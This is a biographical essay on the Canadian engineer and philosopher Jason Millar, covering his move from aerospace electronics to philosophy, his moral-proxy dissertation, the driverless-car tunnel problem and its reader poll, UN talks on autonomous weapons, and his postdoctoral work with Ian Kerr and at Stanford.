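# Jason Millar's career from engineering to philosophy and the University of Ottawa

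## Engineering work and the move to philosophy

Jason Millar is a Canadian engineer and philosopher who studies the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. According to *Jason Millar*, by Ingenuity Labs, he is an associate professor in the Faculty of Engineering at the University of Ottawa and holds the Canada Research Chair (a federally funded research professorship) in the Ethical Engineering of Robotics and AI. He also directs the university's Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL). According to the University of Ottawa's profile, also titled *Jason Millar*, he aims to help engineers bring ethical thinking into their daily work. Millar calls this ethical engineering, and he came to it after a first career designing electronics.

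### Robot ethics and engineering ethics

Robot ethics is the study of moral questions that arise from the design and use of robots and other automated systems. Scholars began to discuss it seriously around 2000. Some ask how people should build and use machines, with concerns such as privacy, bias and jobs. Others ask what ethics the machines themselves should have, a subject called machine ethics. Müller (2020) distinguishes the two in *Ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics*, and Millar is mostly interested in the people who build and use the machines. In a 2015 interview with Carleton University in Ottawa, where he then taught a course on robot ethics, he asked whether a military robot should fire without human oversight, whether a robot that looks after a patient at home may ever deceive that patient, and how far a sociable household robot designed to win its owner's trust may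 act as an agent of the company that sold it.

Engineers had professional ethics long before anyone asked such questions, but it mostly concerned their conduct. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper for university teachers, defines professional ethics as the ethics that practitioners should follow when they act within their profession. Professional bodies set it out in codes, which typically require engineers to be honest about their competence, declare conflicts of interest, and refuse to sign off on work they have not checked. An engineer can follow such a code and still build something that treats its users badly or that nobody should have built.

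Ethics as a part of design concerns what a product does, for whom, and who bears the risk when it goes wrong. The 2017 paper draws on a dissertation by Peter Han for the point that engineers cannot add an ethics module to a finished system and have to build the system to be ethical from the start. *Responsible Robotics* (2023) turns this idea into a teaching module for use within an ordinary technical robotics course. Its students connect design decisions to safety, the feelings of the local community, labour relations, and disparate impact, which means harm that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE launched an ethics initiative in April 2016. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recounts that the initiative spent three years on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document with eight general principles and more than 150 issues and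 recommendations. These efforts all came well after Millar had left engineering.

The border between conduct and design is blurry. *Responsible Robotics* treats the Association for Computing Machinery's professional code as a source of principles for design decisions, and any code that puts public safety first also applies to what engineers build. Millar told Carleton University that "engineering ethics" should widen to include a more philosophically informed analysis of technology, and he pointed to medicine as the precedent. Medical ethics was largely professional ethics until the mid to late twentieth century. Then artificial insemination, life support and genetics raised questions that good professional conduct could not settle, and bioethics developed to address them. Millar thinks automation is changing engineering in the same way.

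The comparison isn't perfect, because a doctor with a hard case can usually talk to the patient or the patient's family, while an engineer decides in advance for thousands of strangers. If anything, this difference helps Millar's argument, since a bad design decision is repeated in every unit sold.

### Aerospace electronics and a guided bomb

Millar's first degree was a Bachelor of Science in engineering physics from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. He then designed information and communications technologies and aerospace electronics "for several years" before returning to university, according to the Ian R. Kerr Archive's *Jason Millar*. This biography, on a site devoted to a law professor with whom he later worked, is the fullest account of what followed his first degree. According to Robohub's *Jason Millar*, an author page on a robotics news site, he designed both processes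 and hardware for leading aerospace and telecommunications corporations. Open Roboethics' *Jason Millar* lists the same two industries.

The public record does not include the names of these corporations or the dates of the degree and the jobs. Several of the biographies share so much wording that they are evidently versions of one text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the Open Roboethics biography, which mentions a report that went to the United Nations in 2016, he has more than twenty years of experience across industry, government and universities. If that count begins with his first engineering job, he probably started work in the 1990s. He was back at university in time to spend several years on a research project that received funding in late 2003 and ended in 2009.

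Nicole Findlay's *Robot Ethics*, an undated profile for Carleton University, describes the only episode from these years that is recorded in detail. It was probably written in 2016 or later, because it mentions the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo against human players. Early in his career, Millar worked for a large aerospace company, where he helped design electronic assemblies for commercial and military aircraft and the International Space Station. The assemblies were normally rectangular, but he was once given a "big green donut", unlike anything he had worked on, which turned out to be part of a guided bomb.

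Findlay writes that this was the first time the ethical implications of his engineering made him question how people think about, design and use technology. He told her that his engineering education had given him no "intellectual toolkit" for the question.

A code of conduct would not have helped, because nothing in the story suggests that anyone behaved improperly. The firm had a customer, the part had a specification, and a conscientious engineer would have made it work. Millar was bothered by the part's purpose, which rules about competence or conflicts of interest do not address. In Findlay's account, the episode left him with a question he had no means of answering. She does not report what he did next, including whether he finished the job, asked to be taken off it, or raised it with anyone at the firm. She also does not attribute to him any verdict on weapons work in general.

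### The political philosophy elective

Engineering students can take few courses outside their field, and one of Millar's was in political philosophy. He told Carleton University that a few years after he graduated, he was working as an engineer and still could not get the course out of his head. In the course, he had been impressed by a thought experiment by John Rawls, the Harvard philosopher who published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971.

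Rawls wanted principles for what he called the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions: the constitution and the courts, the rules of property and exchange, and the family. People bargain from unequal positions, so the obvious method, having everyone agree on the principles, will tend to suit the strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates this with John Locke's older social contract, in which the parties know who they are. On Rawls's reading, most of Locke's parties, including all the women and every man without enough property, could rationally give up their equal political rights to get the benefits of living under a government.

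As a remedy, Rawls imagines a meeting, which he calls the original position, where free and equal people permanently choose the principles that will govern their society. They choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the history of philosophy. Before they choose, a "veil of ignorance" hides everything particular about them, including their talents, sex, race, class, religion and idea of a good life, as well as the circumstances of their society. They keep their general knowledge of economics, psychology and the sciences. They also know that they will want things such as liberty, opportunities and income, whoever they turn out to be.

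Suppose someone at the meeting proposes that only Christians may own property. Nobody can sensibly accept, because anyone might turn out not to be a Christian when the veil lifts. The same reasoning rules out any rule that favours one race or sex. Rawls thought the parties would be very cautious because they cannot estimate their odds of landing in one position or another, so they would try to make the worst position as good as possible. They would first guarantee everyone the same basic liberties. Then they would allow inequalities only if people have a fair and equal chance at the better positions and the differences in income and wealth most benefit those who have least. Where these demands conflict, liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the rule about the worst off.

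Rawls argued that because the parties choose in a fair situation, the principles they choose are fair, and so are the laws and institutions that those principles require. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, since only real contracts create obligations. Rawls's defence is that the original position is meant to help people work out what their existing convictions about justice commit them to, not to create obligations. Robert Nozick objected more fundamentally that individuals have rights, including property rights, before there is any society to cooperate in, which would make the original position the wrong place to start.

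Millar told Carleton University that Rawls's argument looked to him like a way of "designing" a society, "a sort of social blueprint", and that its practical approach to social justice would naturally appeal to an engineer. The method does resemble engineering. Rawls states a problem, sets the constraints, and follows a procedure to reach requirements that anyone can use to check an actual constitution or tax system. The veil of ignorance also resembles the way good designers try to plan for users who may be nothing like themselves. Rawls's principles are closer to a specification than a blueprint, though, because they let people judge whether a society meets the requirements but leave open a good deal about how to build one that does. Millar said that a philosophical argument that sticks does change the world, but more slowly than engineering does, and with more difficulty than "designing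 a widget".

The two accounts of why he changed careers emphasize different things. Asked in a 2015 interview why he went back to school, Millar talked about the elective and did not mention the bomb. Findlay opens with the bomb, then presents the elective as what connected his design work to the ethical questions it raised. The accounts are compatible. The bomb part gave him a problem, and the course, which he had taken earlier and kept thinking about, gave him an example of how somebody might reason about such a problem. Both are recollections from years afterwards, in articles that a university published about one of its own teachers, and such stories tend to get tidier with retelling. Neither dates the bomb episode, so it is impossible to say how soon after it he left.

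### Philosophy and privacy in Ottawa

Millar started again as an undergraduate, taking a B.A. and then an M.A. in philosophy at the University of Ottawa. The Ian R. Kerr Archive lists a master's scholarship from the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) among his awards. The biographies contain no dates for either degree.

While he was there he worked for several years on On the Identity Trail, a research project on anonymity, identity and privacy. The principal investigator was Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at Ottawa and would later supervise Millar's postdoctoral work. In December 2003 a contributor to Politech, a mailing list on technology and politics, relayed the news that Kerr had won a grant of four million Canadian dollars for the project. In *Lessons From the Identity Trail*, Kerr's colleague Michael Geist (2009) ranked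 the grant among the largest in SSHRC's history and wrote that the project involved dozens of experts. CIPPIC's *On the Identity Trail Project*, a page by one of the participating groups, describes a four-year programme that combined philosophy, psychology, technology and law. The project suited a former engineer with a new interest in ethics because people from both fields were already working on the same questions there.

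The project's members compared the law in Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Italy. Their main finding, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2009), was that anonymity had little protection and that there was a growing preference for laws that require people to identify themselves. One everyday example was shops asking for and recording a driver's licence when a customer returns a purchase. Kerr said that many of the researchers had suspected from the start that the law was undermining anonymity, and that they were right.

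Millar also worked for the Privacy Commissioner's office, the federal body that oversees privacy law. He was a Technology Policy Analyst there during his M.A., according to Carleton University's *Jason Millar*. The Centre for Law, Technology and Society, a research group at the University of Ottawa, says he wrote or co-wrote technology policy reports for the office but doesn't list them. He may have got the job through On the Identity Trail, which had collaborated with the office on student training, although none of his biographers makes this connection.

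His first notable publication, a chapter on privacy, came out of the same project. It appeared in *Lessons from the Identity Trail* (2009), which collected the researchers' work and was the first book that Oxford University Press issued under a Creative Commons licence, making it free to read. Millar's biographers mention the chapter without giving its title. It is almost certainly the sixth, "Core Privacy: A Problem for Predictive Data Mining", though Schweitzer Online's table of contents for the book does not say who wrote each chapter.

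Ordinary privacy rules handle the problem in that title badly. Data mining is the search for patterns in large collections of records, and it becomes predictive when somebody uses those patterns to guess at facts that are not in the records. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2012) later listed uses in retail, policing and monitoring disease outbreaks, and judged that the effect on privacy can range from neutral to invasive, depending on the application. In *Predictive Privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) explains that in the invasive cases an algorithm compares what is known about one person, such as browsing history or location, with the records of many thousands of others, and infers something the person never disclosed. He counts the prediction as a violation of privacy when someone uses it to make decisions about that person, even if nobody has stolen any data or broken the anonymity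 of a data set. Mühlhoff was making his own case fourteen years after the Oxford book, so his definition explains the problem but should not be taken as Millar's argument about it.

Codes of professional conduct tend to miss this sort of problem, since the harm can come from a system that works as its engineers intended. Millar then returned to Queen's for a doctorate, which he finished in 2015 with a thesis on machines that make ethical decisions on behalf of their users.

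## The doctorate at Queen's University and the first work on driverless cars

Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics*, is dated 29 October 2015. He had already presented its main idea in May 2014 at an IEEE symposium on ethics in engineering, where the paper won first prize in its category, according to Carleton University's biography of him. He then published the idea in a journal article in June 2015. He was also teaching robot ethics at Carleton by mid-2014.

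Before he finished the doctorate, he completed two clinical bioethics internships, at Kingston General Hospital and at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario. He also wrote a report on electronic health tools for patients for Health Canada, the federal health department, and sat on Algonquin College's research ethics board for three years. The dissertation's central analogy comes from hospital ethics, but neither Carleton's biography nor the one at the Ian R. Kerr Archive connects the dissertation with the internships or gives their dates.

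### Machines as moral proxies

When patients are too ill to decide about their own treatment, somebody else has to decide for them. Millar calls this person a moral proxy. In the dissertation he argues that people now hand ethical decisions to machines in much the same way, and he calls these machines technological moral proxies. His examples are machines that decide when to use lethal force, when to perform a life-saving medical intervention, and how to steer a car through chaotic traffic.

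Millar explained in *Technology as moral proxy* (2014) that a technology is a moral proxy when it provides a "material answer" to a moral question that comes up while somebody is using it. Most machines do not do this. His main medical case is the implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Most patients welcome the shock, but for someone already dying of another illness, whether to have it is the same sort of question as whether to accept resuscitation. Leaving the device on means accepting the shock and turning it off means refusing it, so an engineer who leaves out the off switch decides for every patient who carries one.

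Millar draws the analogy because he wants to borrow the rules bioethics already has for human proxies. Doctors may not normally impose treatment on a competent patient, even for the patient's own good. Doing so is paternalism, and it goes against informed consent, which requires that patients understand the decision, make it freely, have a reasonably full set of options, and can change their minds. A designer who fixes the answer to a patient's moral question in advance can unintentionally violate all of these conditions, and the patient may not even know there was a choice. Millar therefore argues that designers need a method for finding such decisions before the product ships.

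In his dissertation, *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) begins with technological neutrality, the view that a technology such as a defibrillator is only a tool and that any moral praise or blame belongs to the people who make and use it. He dismisses the line that guns don't kill people as trite, and draws his answer from science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. A standard example is the speed bump. A town that installs one delegates to it the job of slowing drivers down, and it slows all of them, including those who object and those with an ambulance behind them. Millar uses the field's vocabulary to show that the ethical problem is in the design, which makes it a problem for engineers and regulators.

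Millar's argument doesn't require anyone to believe that machines are moral agents. A defender of neutrality could place all the responsibility on the designer and still accept his practical conclusion, because Millar also wants designers to answer for what they build into a product.

Nobody wants to be consulted about everything a machine does, so Millar next has to separate acceptable delegation from unacceptable delegation. He offers what he calls a rudimentary taxonomy. His writing on cars from the previous year contains a test that would partly serve the same purpose, again drawn from health care. Doctors need explicit consent for serious interventions and can assume it for minor ones. Similarly, a designer should look for every point at which the product might override what its user wants, then ask which of these are serious enough that the user should choose. The result depends almost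 entirely on what counts as serious, which the test leaves to judgment. Medicine also relies on judgment here, but it has many more settled cases to guide it.

The dissertation ends by combining these pieces into a practical "tool" that designers or regulators could use to analyze a robot that automates ethical decisions. This was an unusual ending for a philosophy thesis, and it fits his complaint that his engineering education had not equipped him to think about such questions. He told Carleton University that he was designing evaluation frameworks to keep engineers out of the "hard coding trap", meaning building one fixed answer into a product when the user should decide.

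The borrowing from bioethics also gives more substance to his claim that engineering ethics must widen as medical ethics once did. He said in the same interview that many engineers and designers at a recent workshop on human–robot interaction agreed that professional ethics was too narrow for automation. They wanted technical people to work with philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and others. People who attend such a workshop are more likely than most engineers to think this, so their agreement is weak evidence that engineers in general were changing their minds.

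### The tunnel problem

Millar applied the argument to driverless cars with a thought experiment he called the tunnel problem, published in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are in a driverless car heading quickly towards a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child tries to cross just in front of the entrance, trips, and lies in the middle of the lane. Should the car go straight on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you?

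This is a version of the trolley problem, an older family of puzzles about runaway trolleys and bystanders. Philosophers usually ask which death is the better outcome. Millar thinks that who gets to decide matters just as much, and that people had hardly discussed that question. The obvious candidate is the designer, who has to program the car to do something.

Millar argues that designers should not make this choice. Both outcomes are terrible and neither is clearly correct, so a designer who picks one for all cars can only pick arbitrarily. For the person inside, the choice is effectively an end-of-life decision. Hospitals routinely leave such decisions to the person whose life is at stake, such as whether to have chemotherapy for cancer or CPR when dying. Millar sees nothing about a car that justifies treating people differently. He calls it "paternalism by design" when designers choose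 for the passenger, and argues that their technical ability to make the choice doesn't give them the moral authority to do so.

He expects passengers to choose differently. A very old driver might always sacrifice herself to save a child. A committed animal lover might hit the wall even to spare a deer, and perhaps most people would stay on course. Millar considers all of these reasonable answers to an impossible situation, and he thinks respecting autonomy means letting the passenger choose. He concedes that passengers can't be asked about every possible crash. Too many questions would hold back a technology that should reduce the number of crashes overall, so he would apply the proportional test and ask only about serious matters.

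Millar told Carleton University that it would be a mistake to ask a large number of people what they would want and program the majority's answer into every car, as an engineer might suggest, because this treats a deeply personal ethical problem as a technical one. If two-thirds of people wanted the car to go straight, the remaining third would ride in cars that would kill a child to save them, against their own convictions. A hospital would not override a patient's refusal of resuscitation just because most patients accept it. The same objection would apply if the majority favoured the wall, because the minority would then die for a choice they had rejected.

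### The reader poll

Millar had some poll data to support the claim that people disagree. In June 2014, the Open Roboethics Initiative (ORI), a group he belonged to that polled the public about robots, put the tunnel problem to readers of Robohub. Anyone who visited the site could answer. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die* (2014), which Millar co-wrote, reports responses from 93 men and 20 women, with 43% of the participants aged 25 to 34.

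Of these, 64% wanted the car to go straight and kill the child, while 36% wanted it to swerve and kill the passenger. Millar later rounded the smaller figure up to "close to 40%". Nearly half (48%) said the question was easy, with about the same share in both camps. Asked who should decide, 44% named the passenger, 33% lawmakers, and only 12% the manufacturer or designer.

According to Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), the most common reason for going straight was that the child was at fault for being there (32%). Another 20% thought a car should always put its passenger first, some because they had paid for it, and 13% worried that fewer people would buy cars that did otherwise, which would be worse for society overall. Among those who chose the wall, 36% gave altruistic reasons and 14% said that the child had more years left. Another 14% gave no real reason and said the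 car should be able to slow down in time. The version of the problem that Millar gave Carleton University the following year rules out that answer because the car cannot brake in time.

A poll like this can't show what the public thinks. Its respondents were readers of a robotics website who chose to take part, and more than four-fifths of them were men. Even a random sample of 113 people would leave a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the 36% figure, and the 12% who favoured manufacturers amount to roughly fourteen people. Readers were also invited to take the poll in an article where Millar argues at length that designers should not choose, so some respondents had probably just read the case for one answer to the question of who should decide.

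More respondents would not have fixed the problem of self-selection. The Moral Machine, a later online experiment led by a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also relied on people who chose to take part, some 2.3 million of them according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

Still, if Millar's claim is that one fixed answer would override the convictions of many users, he only has to show that a fair number of people sincerely hold each view, and the forty or so respondents who would rather hit the wall are decent evidence of that. The poll supports him much less on who should decide. The passenger came first but fell short of a majority, and a third of respondents preferred lawmakers, mostly because they thought lawmakers would be impartial, democratically legitimate or consistent. Millar treats disagreement about the outcome as a reason to leave the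 choice to individuals. But people also disagree about whether individuals should choose, and society has to settle that question for everyone.

### The child's side of the analogy

The biggest weakness in the comparison with hospitals is that the passenger in the tunnel decides whether somebody else, the child, dies. When a patient or her proxy refuses chemotherapy, the decision is about the patient alone. Millar writes that such questions generally belong to the individual for whom they have direct moral implications, but the passenger's decision has implications at least as direct for the child, who has no say and never agreed to the risk of riding in the car. His article on the tunnel problem does not answer this objection.

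The analogy supports part of what he wants. A passenger who chooses the wall gives up her own life, which is close to a patient's refusal of treatment, and a designer who overruled her would be paternalistic in the ordinary sense. But a passenger who chooses to go straight claims the authority to have another person killed, which no patient has. Respect for autonomy does not obviously extend that far, and at most it seems to establish that a car should let its passenger sacrifice herself.

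Millar could reply that somebody has to decide, that the child has no more say when the designer does it, and that human drivers already make such choices for themselves. These are fair points against letting the designer decide, but they are weaker against letting lawmakers decide, because lawmakers answer to pedestrians as well as passengers and could set a rule for both. The defibrillator supports Millar's argument much better because the shock affects hardly anyone except the patient.

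The objection matters more in ordinary traffic than in tunnels. Scientific American reports that many philosophers and engineers see the trolley dilemma in a car's routine choices, although some of the researchers Millar later joined at Stanford objected to trolley-style cases altogether. One routine choice is how much room to leave a cyclist when there is a truck on the other side. A single pass is far too minor to ask the passenger about, so under the proportional test the designer would choose the setting. Over millions of journeys, that setting could easily decide more deaths than tunnels ever will, and many of the people it affects would be outside the car.

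The tunnel problem became one of the well-known cases in the debate. *The ethical apparatus* (Ganesh, 2021), a doctoral thesis on driverless cars, discusses the versions of the trolley problem by Millar and the philosopher Patrick Lin in a section of their own. Ganesh worries that this way of talking turns ethical decision-making from something people do into something a computer calculates. The criticism doesn't quite fit Millar, since he wanted to keep the decision with a person. But his solution would still turn the passenger's conviction into a setting that the car carries out later, possibly in circumstances the passenger never imagined.

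### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Six months before the date on his dissertation, Millar spoke in Geneva at a United Nations meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which would select and attack targets without a human decision each time. He had first dealt with weapons as an engineer, when he worked on part of a guided bomb. The meeting took place from 13 to 17 April 2015 under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The official programme in UNODA's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* (2015) names him among the experts for the morning of 15 April, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists him under Carleton University.

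His talk was titled "Meaningful Human Control and Dual-Use Technology". Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, an account of the meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describes the subject of the session and the questions governments asked, but not what Millar argued. The session covered technology with both civilian and military uses, and lessons from the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Much of the technology that lets a car find its way through traffic could also help a weapon find a target, so a ban has to cover the weapon without restricting the car. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had told the meeting two days earlier that this was feasible. He thought inspectors could tell from a system's software or hardware whether it allowed meaningful human control, and that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of artificial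 intelligence.

Meaningful human control, the other half of Millar's title, was the most contested phrase of the week. Campaigners for a ban used it to mean that people must keep real control over decisions to target and attack. Wareham reports that 18 of the 32 countries in the opening debate expressed interest in the idea, while France found it too vague. In the discussion after Millar's session, the United States said it was more useful to talk about human judgment at every stage from development to use. Israel argued that autonomous weapons would not really make decisions, because they would operate as humans had designed and programmed them.

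In his dissertation, Millar, like Israel, traces a machine's behaviour back to its designers. But he thinks the ethical problem starts there, since designers may have no authority to settle the question. The hospital analogy also fits weapons less well than cars. A defibrillator acts on its user and a car endangers both its user and others, but a weapon exists to harm someone other than its user. Respect for the user's wishes can hardly justify that, so any case for human control over weapons needs another basis, such as the rights of the people they might kill or the need to hold someone responsible.

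The meeting made no decision on a ban. Its chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, wrote a report for the treaty's members, who were to decide on 13 November whether to continue the talks.

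## Postdoctoral work in Ottawa and at Stanford

After his doctorate, Millar held two postdoctoral fellowships, first at the University of Ottawa and then at Stanford University. The Centre for Law, Technology and Society gives this order, without dates, in its announcement of his later appointment. He was listed as an Ottawa fellow on 3 May 2017, when he spoke to a group of Canadian senators. But Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*, published shortly before an event on 24 May, describes him as a Stanford fellow. He may have moved that spring or held both posts for a while, or one of the sources may have used an old title. He was still at Stanford in March 2018.

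### The fellowship under Ian Kerr

Millar held the Ottawa fellowship at the Faculty of Law and the Centre for Law, Technology and Society. His supervisor was Ian Kerr, who had led the privacy project Millar worked on as a student. Kerr held a joint appointment in law, medicine, philosophy and information studies, according to the University of Ottawa (2019), and taught a course called The Laws of Robotics. He also helped launch We Robot, a conference on robots and the law, according to *Colleagues pay tribute to Ian Kerr* (Chiavetta, 2019). Kerr died in August 2019.

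During the fellowship, Millar continued to teach philosophy at Carleton. He had also designed a graduate seminar in science ethics for the chemistry department at Queen's, according to the Ian R. Kerr Archive.

His research in these years was partly about trust. He told Findlay that much of the design literature covers how to make people trust a system but not whether the system deserves that trust. He used the term "socially awkward technology" for products that break the norms people expect them to follow. His example was Facebook, whose privacy settings sometimes fail to protect users in the way they expect. He thought social robots would make the problem worse, because their makers design them to win people's affection.

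### Expert robots

Millar and Kerr were writing together well before the fellowship. In *Delegation, Relinquishment and Responsibility*, a note on his website, Kerr says they wrote their paper on expert robots for the first We Robot conference, held in Miami in 2012. Millar finished his doctorate three years later. In the published chapter, *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, they ask when people should hand expert decisions over to machines and who is responsible for the result.

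Their main example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and was then adapted for medicine. A robot that paints cars repeats movements its programmers fixed in advance, whereas Watson draws on a huge and constantly changing body of information, so its programmers can understand every line of its code and still fail to predict its answers. Millar and Kerr compare this with human expertise. The sociologist Harry Collins found that scientists usually cannot reproduce an experiment from the published method alone, and have to work alongside someone who knows how to do it. Experts know more than they can write down as rules, and Watson's written rules likewise don't fully explain its success. Millar and Kerr think this makes it reasonable to call such a machine an expert in a weak sense, without claiming that it understands anything.

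They define a robot as an expert if there is strong evidence that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with better results, on average, than the average human expert. Their argument for delegation starts from evidence-based medicine, in which doctors choose the treatment that the best evidence supports. If the evidence shows that a robot chooses better than doctors do, the same principle supports letting the robot choose.

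The difficult cases are disagreements that there is no time to discuss, as in an emergency room or fast traffic. A doctor who overrules the robot will sometimes turn out to be right. Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, because she had no systematic reason at the time to think her judgment was better.

Arithmetic supports Millar and Kerr up to a point. Suppose a robot and a doctor judge the same hundred cases, and the robot gets ninety right and the doctor seventy. However their mistakes overlap, the cases only the robot gets right outnumber those only the doctor gets right by twenty, so always following the robot beats always following the doctor. But the doctor could do better than both policies if she could recognise the cases where the robot tends to fail, for instance by noticing something about the patient that is missing from the records. Millar and Kerr doubt that people can do this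 reliably, because each side in an expert disagreement tends to think the evidence clearly supports it. That is a good reason to be suspicious of overrides, but hospitals could measure how they turn out. If some kinds reliably helped, evidence-based practice would favour allowing them.

Responsibility is a harder question because product liability law is built around defects, and an expert robot that makes an occasional mistake has no defect in the usual sense. When a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, other doctors can testify about how she reached it, and a judge can decide whether she met the standard of care. When a robot gets one wrong, there may be nobody who can explain the diagnosis, and the hospital can only point to the robot's track record. Millar and Kerr find it paradoxical that people adopt the robot because they respect evidence, then have no evidence to explain what it did in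 a particular case. They don't resolve this, or the question of how people might keep some control after they delegate to robots.

Kerr later used the same example as a warning. The University of Ottawa's *Professor Ian Kerr Testified Before the Senate Liberals Open Caucus* (2017) reproduces his notes for a talk to Canadian senators that March. In them, he credited Watson with diagnosing various cancers correctly 90% of the time, against 50% for doctors. He thought malpractice law might push hospitals to follow a machine that outperformed doctors, because ignoring it could fall below the legal standard of care. Medical databases would then fill with decisions made by machines alone, and people would find the errors harder to spot. He wanted the law changed to preserve meaningful human control.

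The chapter seems to conflict with Millar's dissertation, where he warned against machines that settle moral questions for their users. The two are compatible if whether a machine should decide depends on whether people agree on the goal. Nearly everyone wants a correct diagnosis, so the choice of diagnostician can depend on the evidence. People disagree about whether a dying patient should receive a shock from an implanted defibrillator, and no track record can settle that. Millar and Kerr write throughout as if everyone knows which outcomes are desirable. That assumption is much more doubtful in driving, which Millar worked on at Stanford.

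### The Stanford project on ethical programming

Millar was an Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral Fellow at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, according to the Ottawa centre's announcement. Stanford News reported that he also worked on a project at the Center for Automotive Research at Stanford (CARS). The Council of Canadian Academies' biography, written for a March 2021 report, lists him as an affiliate researcher at CARS. He was by then an assistant professor in Ottawa, so this affiliation was separate from the fellowship.

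CARS was already interested in the questions Millar had raised with the tunnel problem. In September 2015 it held an invitation-only workshop for about thirty people from universities, law and industry. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethics* (Center for Automotive Research at Stanford, 2015) gives the agenda, which included a session on whether a car's operator should be able to choose how the car weighs different people's safety. The agenda does not list the participants, so it does not show whether Millar attended.

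The later project was about the ethical programming of vehicles. Stephen Zoepf, the executive director of CARS, described it as a study of the trade-offs between safety and mobility. His examples were whether automated vehicles should have a designated right of way and how fast the rules should let them travel. A fleet limited to a very low speed would kill hardly anyone, but few people would find it useful, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for faster travel.

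Millar's part was to work out how engineers could apply the knowledge of philosophers and other academics in their daily design work. He told Stanford News that the aim was to address concerns at the start, by "designing good technology that fits into people's social worlds". This continued the practical side of his dissertation, which had ended with a tool for designers.

### The disagreement over the trolley problem

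Zoepf and Chris Gerdes, a professor of mechanical engineering, thought agonizing over the trolley problem did not help; "It's not productive," Zoepf said. People make all sorts of bad decisions when driving, and he saw no reason to reject a machine that improves on them. He thought the more important ethical question was how much risk society would accept from self-driving cars.

Millar had become known in this debate for a trolley-style case, but his position at Stanford was broader. In Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018), he said that whether a machine is better than the average human depends on what "better" means, and that "the set of criteria you use is negotiable".

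For example, suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Pedestrians could reasonably object that car occupants got the benefit while they themselves faced more danger. More driving data would not settle the dispute, because both sides could already agree on the numbers.

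This is a problem for Zoepf's question about why anyone would refuse an improvement, but much less so for his research, because asking how much risk society will accept, or how much danger it will tolerate for more speed, is already a way of negotiating the criteria. He and Millar differed mainly over whether rare dilemmas are a useful way to approach the subject. Zoepf has a point there, since speed and right of way affect every journey.

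Gerdes later developed a positive answer with collaborators at Ford. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, he proposes that automated cars follow the existing social contract among drivers, as traffic law and the courts set it out. A car owes a duty of care to everyone on the road. It should obey the traffic code unless it has to break it to avoid a collision, so it may cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if nothing is coming the other way. If another person causes the danger, the car should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, but without involving anyone else. It may not swerve into an oncoming car on the theory that the crash would do less harm. Gerdes thinks that nobody can reliably make such calculations in the moment, and that a manufacturer who tried would probably face serious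 liability.

Gerdes agrees that it is fair to ask what a car will do in an unavoidable crash, since it will do something whether or not anyone planned it. His rule largely avoids Millar's complaint about designers who make arbitrary moral choices, because legislatures and courts have already made most of those choices.

Gerdes and Millar still differ over what the passenger may choose. In the tunnel, Gerdes's rule would probably have the car brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane. He finds the idea of cars sacrificing their passengers unpalatable, although he is talking there about sacrifices to save a larger number of people. Millar would want passengers to be free to choose the wall instead, and the duty to other road users does not obviously rule that out. Letting passengers shift danger onto others would be much harder to justify under Gerdes's approach. Rob Reich, who directed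 the ethics center where Millar held his fellowship, said things would get "a lot trickier" if carmakers let consumers decide whose safety comes first. That worry is reasonable, since Stanford Magazine mentions surveys from 2016 in which people approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good but said they would not buy one.

Traffic law does not remove the need to negotiate, either. Gerdes says the duty of care comes down to a few rules, such as keeping a safe distance and driving at a "reasonable and prudent speed". Someone still has to turn "reasonable" into a number, and Millar's question about criteria applies to them.

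### Vehicle policy in Canada and the United States

In the spring of 2016 Millar argued that governments should play a larger role in programming driverless vehicles. He said carmakers lacked the expertise to decide matters such as how a car should swerve to avoid an accident, according to Global News' *Driverless cars forcing government regulators to deal with ethical dilemma*. The federal budget had just set aside 7.3 million Canadian dollars over two years for motor vehicle safety, including work on rules for automated vehicles, and advocates for the technology and car industries wanted the government to regulate lightly. Millar had earlier argued that passengers should make the most serious choices themselves. The two positions are consistent if regulators decide which choices a carmaker must leave to the passenger, but he did not say this in the article. He also wrote or co-wrote reports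 for Transport Canada, the federal transport department.

According to Millar's Open Roboethics biography, his involvement with CARS "played a role in influencing" the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which the US government released in September 2016. The institute wrote this about one of its own leading members, and no independent source confirms it.

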